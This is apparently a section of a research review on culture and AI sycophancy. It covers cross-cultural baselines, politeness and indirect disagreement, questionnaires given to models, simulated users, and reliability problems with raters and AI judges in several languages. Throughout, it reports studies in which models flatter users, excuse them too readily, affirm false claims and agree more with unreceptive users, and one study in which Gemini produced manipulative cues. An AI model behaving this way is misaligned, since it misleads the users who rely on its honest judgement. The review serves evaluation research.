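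The strongest evidence that findings about how people influence each other also apply to AI assistants comes from the second sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A reply influenced people's judgement about equally whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI might matter more outside the United States.

Praise from an assistant may have less effect than praise from a person when its value depends on others hearing it. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often has an audience, while an assistant usually flatters its user in private. Heine and Hamamura discuss the idea that people everywhere want to be seen as good by the standards of their culture, and that in East Asia this means maintaining face, or one's standing in the eyes of others. Private praise from an assistant doesn't improve that standing, so it might affect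 East Asian users less than the same praise in a group chat with colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Agreeing in public and believing in private

The classic conformity experiments might measure the wrong response, even if people respond to assistants exactly as they do to other people. Participants who went along with the group in experiments like Asch's typically did so only in public and privately kept to their own judgement. With an assistant, the greater worry is that users come to believe what it tells them. Bond and Smith say their results apply only to public compliance. They expect cultural differences to be even larger for matters of opinion, but their data can't test that.

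"Conformity" is a Western description of going along with a group's mistake. Where people value harmony, the same behaviour may count as tact. A tactful user might type "you're right" to an assistant without changing her plans, so researchers who scored only the transcript would overestimate the assistant's influence on her.

People who conform in a room of peers may also conform in a private chat. Conformity was no lower on average in experiments where the group could not learn the participant's answer, although only 14 of the 133 experiments were designed this way. People might also give polite but insincere answers in the questionnaire that follows a chat. To check for this, researchers could ask again weeks later, or let participants bet part of their payment on a factual question, so that an insincere answer would cost them money.

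### What experiments with AI have tested

Researchers have tested few of these predictions with AI assistants.

| Prediction | Test with an AI assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People respond to a reply in the same way whether a human or an AI wrote it | Cheng and colleagues, in the US | Held for judgements of a conflict, but not for trust |
| Japanese users welcome humanlike machines | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in six countries | Failed in an exploratory comparison |
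| Users in collectivist countries give way more to an assistant that argues with them | None that compares treatment effects | Guess |
| Praise affects East Asian users less | None | Guess |
| Reminders of past behaviour work better on Americans, and news of what others do works better on Poles | None | Guess |
| Emotional arguments have a greater advantage in collectivist countries | None | Guess |
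| Matching arguments to a country's values adds a little persuasion | None across countries | Guess; any gain is probably small |

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite religious traditions that attribute spirit to objects as a reason to expect openness to humanlike AI in Japan, yet their Japanese participants rated one humanlike version less favourably than the plain one. This prediction sounded at least as plausible as the others, which is a reason to be cautious about them too. The Google DeepMind study included India, but its published comparisons of countries don't isolate the effect of the AI, so they don't test whether people in a more collectivist country give way more.

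The prediction about emotional arguments has the broadest evidence, with samples from 22 countries and messages that resemble what an assistant might write. It is also easy to test, because researchers could instruct the same model to argue emotionally with a random half of the participants in each country and factually with the rest. The prediction about praise is the weakest, because it infers how people respond to flattery from how they rate themselves when no one has flattered them.

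A single experiment could show whether cross-cultural findings about persuasion by people also apply to persuasion by AI. Researchers in Japan and the United States would give participants the same prepared advice, telling a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Some participants in each half would receive a neutral control text instead. If the advice changed Japanese participants' views more than Americans' under both labels, cross-cultural psychology would be a reasonable guide to AI users, at least for that kind of advice. If the gap appeared only under the human label, researchers would have to study responses to assistants country by country.

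## Judging model behaviour across cultures

Evaluators also apply ideas about culture to the assistant itself. They compare its replies with advice from people, give it questionnaires written for people, tell it to play users from different countries, and ask raters and AI judges to score its replies in several languages. Each practice can make the assistant look more sycophantic towards one group than another even when it treats both alike, or hide a real difference in how it treats them.

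### Whose advice sets the standard

Suppose people giving advice about quarrels side with the asker in 39% of cases in one country and 55% in another, and an assistant does so in 80% of cases in both. Measured against local advice, the assistant is too agreeable by 41 percentage points in the first country and 25 in the second. The smaller gap shows that users in the second country get less sycophancy only if local advice is a fair standard. If people there rarely criticise anyone openly, some of their support for askers may be undeserved too.

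*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses of eight models with people's answers to 3,027 personal questions and with the top comments on 4,000 posts from AmITheAsshole, an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models excused 42% of the writers whom the top comment had blamed.

That verdict represents one commenter and the people who voted for the comment, all of whom chose to judge strangers in English. Readers in another country might excuse some of the same writers. Suppose they would excuse 20 out of every 100, and a model excuses 42. If the model's 42 include all 20, it is too lenient towards 22 of the 80 writers whom local readers blame, or 28%. If they include none of the 20, the figure is 42 of the 80, or 53%. Researchers can't convert the Reddit figure into a local one without asking local readers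 about the same posts.

The adviser's role matters as well as the country. Anonymous commenters can be blunter than friends or counsellors. Comparing an American forum with a Japanese newspaper's advice column would therefore mix differences between countries with differences between forums and columns. A fair baseline needs people in each country to answer the same questions in the same role.

Even asking models the same questions across cultures is hard. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) reports that four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, significantly so in three of them. But one model's sycophancy stayed close to the English level when the prompts were translated literally instead of rewritten for an Indian setting. The rewriting may therefore explain more of the gap than the language does, although the estimate from that one model is very imprecise. A rewritten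 dilemma needs its own human baseline, because Hindi speakers may also side with the asker more often in the new version.

### Courteous wording and changes of position

According to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, people speak indirectly to protect their own face or the other person's. As *CEI* (2026) summarises it, they become more indirect when the threat to face is more serious and when the difference in power is greater. Contradicting someone threatens face. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites evidence that speakers in various cultures avoid contradicting others explicitly, and that people soften their words even to robots.

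Cultures differ in how much speakers leave unsaid. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes high-context cultures, common in East Asia, in which people convey much of their meaning through shared background. In an example from *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), a manager asks whether a report will be ready by five, and a Japanese employee answers "It is possible" to signal doubt. An American manager could easily take that as a yes.

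This creates a problem for tests that treat indirect wording as sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, and its test, ELEPHANT, includes hedging and tentative suggestions in the score. The table shows how often four behaviours appeared in models' and people's replies to the personal questions.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
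| Used indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways of coping, not ways of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

The average gap between models and people is 47 points. Cheng and colleagues classify the first two behaviours (reassurance and indirect language) as matters of expression and the last two as matters of content. For content alone, the average gap is 33 points, so the models were still more accommodating than people, but a good part of the overall gap comes from how they phrase their replies. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to take polite advice than harsh advice, so an indirect reply may be more effective.

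Persian *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, shows that a reply can be polite in manner but take a position that custom considers wrong. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger that the ride is free, custom expects the passenger to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested models on 450 role-play scenarios, most of which called for *taarof*. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what custom expected. A typical failure was to accept an offer with warm thanks.

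The benchmark shows how a scorer who takes words literally could misjudge sycophancy, though it does not measure sycophancy itself. The passenger who insists on paying is being courteous, even while contradicting the driver. Someone who deflects a compliment by praising the other person may only be following the ritual, but an English-speaking scorer might record it as flattery.

Scorers can also mistake indirect disagreement for agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The user asked for study materials or academic papers about a false statement, and the researchers labelled each phrase in the reply that challenged or affirmed it. Overall, 65.3% of replies challenged the statement at least once. In Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, most of those replies did so only indirectly, for example by calling it controversial.

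Suppose an assistant challenges 65% of false claims in each of two languages, but its challenges include an outright refutation 55% of the time in one language and 40% in the other. A scorer who counts only refutations will record disagreement in 36% of replies in the first language and 26% in the second. The apparent 10-point gap in sycophancy comes entirely from how the assistant words its challenges.

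But users can miss an indirect correction even if the scorer recognises it. In an experiment with 300 people, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that replies containing a challenge could still come across as neutral or affirming, and that this may leave false beliefs uncorrected. Across all models and languages, 29.4% of replies mixed challenge with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. A scorer that labels an indirect correction sycophantic therefore misses the challenge in the reply, but may still correctly predict the reply's effect on the user.

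Evaluators can separate agreement from politeness by asking speakers of each language whether the assistant agreed with the claim and then, separately, how polite it was. They shouldn't assume that indirect replies in a language reflect its speakers' culture. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, although sociolinguists have described compliments as common in American English and more constrained in South and East Asia.

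### Giving models culture questionnaires

Researchers have also given models the current 24-question version of Hofstede's questionnaire, which yields the four scores described earlier plus scores for long-term orientation and indulgence. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave it to each of eight models 50 times, then added up the differences between each model's scores and those of six countries.

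Five of the eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. When told to answer for France, all eight were closer to the United States than to France.

These distances are sensitive to small changes, as the formula for power distance shows:

score = 35 × (*m*7 − *m*2) + 25 × (*m*20 − *m*23) + constant

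Here *m*7 is the average answer to question 7 on a five-point scale, and so on. If that average rises by half a point, the score rises by 17.5 points. Luther and Brown call alignment strong when a model's scores differ from a country's by no more than 15 points on average.

Researchers choose the constant so that the scores of all the populations in a study centre on 50, so a model's score also depends on which other models and prompts the study includes. DeepSeek-V3 was 97.1 points from the United States in *The American Ghost in the Machine* but 68.5 points away in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a study by the same two researchers with fewer repetitions and a different set of populations. That difference is enough to turn a moderate alignment into a strong one. The language of the questions also affects alignment. GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China when it answered in Chinese, but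 leaned slightly towards the United States when it answered in English.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much such results depend on format. They asked five models 180 opinion questions from international surveys, reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's average answers in 15 countries.

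In one test, Khan and colleagues examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model produced a ranking when it had to choose between countries, but when they added the option "no preference", it chose that every time. Most of their models date from 2024, and newer ones may answer more consistently, but a score is weak evidence about a model's culture unless it has been shown to hold when the wording and format change.

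A stable score might not predict how a model treats its users. People's answers about bosses and free time are linked to habits learned over a lifetime, but a model's answers need not be linked to its behaviour in the same way. Researchers also changed the questions to get models to respond. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel", so the answers describe what the model predicts about people. A model could predict that most people defer to their boss without deferring to anyone itself. Tenzer and colleagues similarly note that a model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a superior.

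Scenario tests come closer to measuring behaviour. For *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025), Guo, Jiang and colleagues wrote 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish set in situations such as food festivals and art exhibitions, but these still mostly test what a model knows about cultures. To find out whether scores on these tests predict sycophancy, researchers would have to measure the stance shift of many models and correlate it with the scores. With only eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

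### Simulating users from different cultures

Simulated users, such as a model told to answer as a Nigerian or a Brazilian, cost less than recruiting participants in ten countries, but comparisons with real people give little support for using them. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. A prompt optimised with examples of real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94, so real answers from Brazilians would still usually be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than answers from a model told to respond as a Nigerian.

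The taarof scenarios also test simulation, because the models had to play people in Iran. With English prompts, no model did what custom expected in more than 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof. The 11 native Persian speakers scored 81.8%, and the 11 people with no Iranian background scored 42.3%, so the models prompted in English behaved much like non-Iranians. Persian prompts helped considerably, raising DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%. Researchers who simulate users should therefore at least prompt the model in those users' own language.

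Simulated users can also change how the assistant behaves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 64.5% of Gemini's replies to simulated users contained manipulative cues, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real participants under the same explicit steering. The simulated users varied in expertise and resistance rather than culture, but relying on simulation could similarly distort a comparison of what users in different countries are exposed to.

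For research on susceptibility, simulated users must match the ordinary opinions of real users in each group and also change their answers as much as those users do. The table shows invented ratings, on a 7-point scale, of how much users think they are in the right after two kinds of reply.

| | Neutral reply | Sycophantic reply | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, country A | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
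| Real people, country B | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Simulated users, country A | 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Simulated users, country B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The simulation perfectly reproduces both countries' answers after the neutral reply, but it exaggerates the effect of sycophancy and misses how that effect differs between the countries. This could happen if the underlying model tends to agree with whatever it has just read. Simulated users are useful for finding faults in a questionnaire or chat interface before real people see it. They can't replace people in estimating how an effect differs between groups unless someone has already shown that they reproduce similar differences.

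### When raters and AI judges disagree

Evaluators usually report how well two raters agree with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. *Pushback in a Haystack* gives these values for labelling challenges and affirmations:

| Language | Two native speakers | Native speakers and AI judge |
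|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The AI judge did worst in Yoruba, the language in which the two speakers agreed most. But the speakers' measured agreement is probably too high in every language except English, because both speakers started from the same proposed labels and then corrected them. The lead annotator had made those labels from an English translation, and any mistake that neither speaker noticed counted as agreement.

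*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether models had refused a request. The judge's agreement with a native speaker's review ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in four Indian languages but was only 0.56 in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 of 320 labels. Each language had one reviewer, who could see the judge's label, so even the high values may overstate the agreement. A second AI judge agreed with the first at 0.86 or better in every language, including Telugu. Two AI judges can therefore agree and both be wrong, so checking labels with a second model does not replace review by a native speaker.

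Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu errors, so a test with few prompts could miss such a problem entirely or greatly exaggerate it.

Unequal accuracy can create a difference between languages:

measured rate = true rate × share of cases caught + (1 − true rate) × share of false alarms

Suppose 30% of replies are sycophantic in both languages. In the first, the judge catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, so it reports 30.6%. In the second, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%, so it reports 24.5%. A true stance shift of 40 points would appear as 37 in the first language and 26 in the second. Researchers can correct the error if native speakers have checked enough replies to estimate the share the judge catches and the share it wrongly flags. In the second language, (24.5 − 5) / (70 − 5) gives the true 30%. Kappa alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether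 the judge finds too much sycophancy or too little.

When people from different countries disagree, neither side is necessarily wrong. If eight of ten raters are American, a majority vote will mostly reflect American opinion, and averaging will hide the disagreement. Reporting each country's ratings separately avoids this. Raters from one country can also agree with one another and still misjudge another culture's customs. In the taarof study, participants without an Iranian background agreed with one another 76% of the time, although most of their answers to the taarof scenarios went against Persian custom.

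### One standard, local standards or a standard for each user

A single standard for all cultures suits questions of fact. A false claim about a vaccine is equally false in Hindi and English, and users of both languages have the same interest in a correction. Aldahlawi and colleagues rely on such a standard when they count "language-exclusive" sycophancy, in which a model agrees with an opinion in only one language. A single standard also lets researchers compare countries directly. The objection is that somebody has to set the standard for personal advice. If the verdicts come from Reddit, a developer would be applying one forum's view of what adult children owe their parents, for example, to families everywhere.

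An assistant that follows local standards won't treat ordinary tact as flattery, or tell users that they have wronged relatives by doing what everyone around them considers a duty. But a local majority can be unfair to people in the same country. If most people somewhere excuse a husband who reads his wife's messages, an assistant that excuses him meets the local standard, even if that is unfair to his wife. Local baselines can also make a problem look smaller than it is. An assistant that affirms 80% of users everywhere appears only 25 points too agreeable in a country where the baseline is 55%.

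Developers would also have to decide who belongs to which culture, and nationality and language are crude guides. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that dividing cultures into high-context and low-context can treat each one as uniform. In the taarof study, heritage speakers' answers matched custom in 60% of the scenarios that called for taarof, about midway between native speakers and people with no Iranian background. An assistant that gave everyone with a Persian name the full ritual would be stereotyping many of them. Tailoring answers to a culture might not even work, given that models told to answer for France moved closer to the United States.

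Adjusting how much an assistant agrees with each user avoids stereotyping by country, at least if the assistant goes by what users ask for instead of guessing from their background. The MIT researchers whom LaMontagne interviewed suggest that an unsure new employee might benefit from more encouragement and an experienced manager from less. But this approach risks contradicting people least when they most dislike it, even if they are badly wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models already agree inappropriately more often with users who seem unreceptive, and a developer who adjusted agreement to users' preferences would be deliberately producing the same pattern.

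These objections apply mostly to changes in what the assistant says, and less to changes in how it says it. The most defensible policy is therefore to keep the assistant's position the same for everyone and let users choose how the assistant expresses it. Such adaptation seems feasible, since Tenzer and colleagues found that instructions tailored to Japanese readers can make translated e-mails fit Japanese norms better. The developer would then need to check, in each language, that users can still tell when the assistant disagrees with them, and make the wording plainer wherever they can't.

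Moral advice may have no neutral position, so evaluators can publish the assistant's raw affirmation rate alongside the human rate in each country. Readers who reject one baseline can then apply another.
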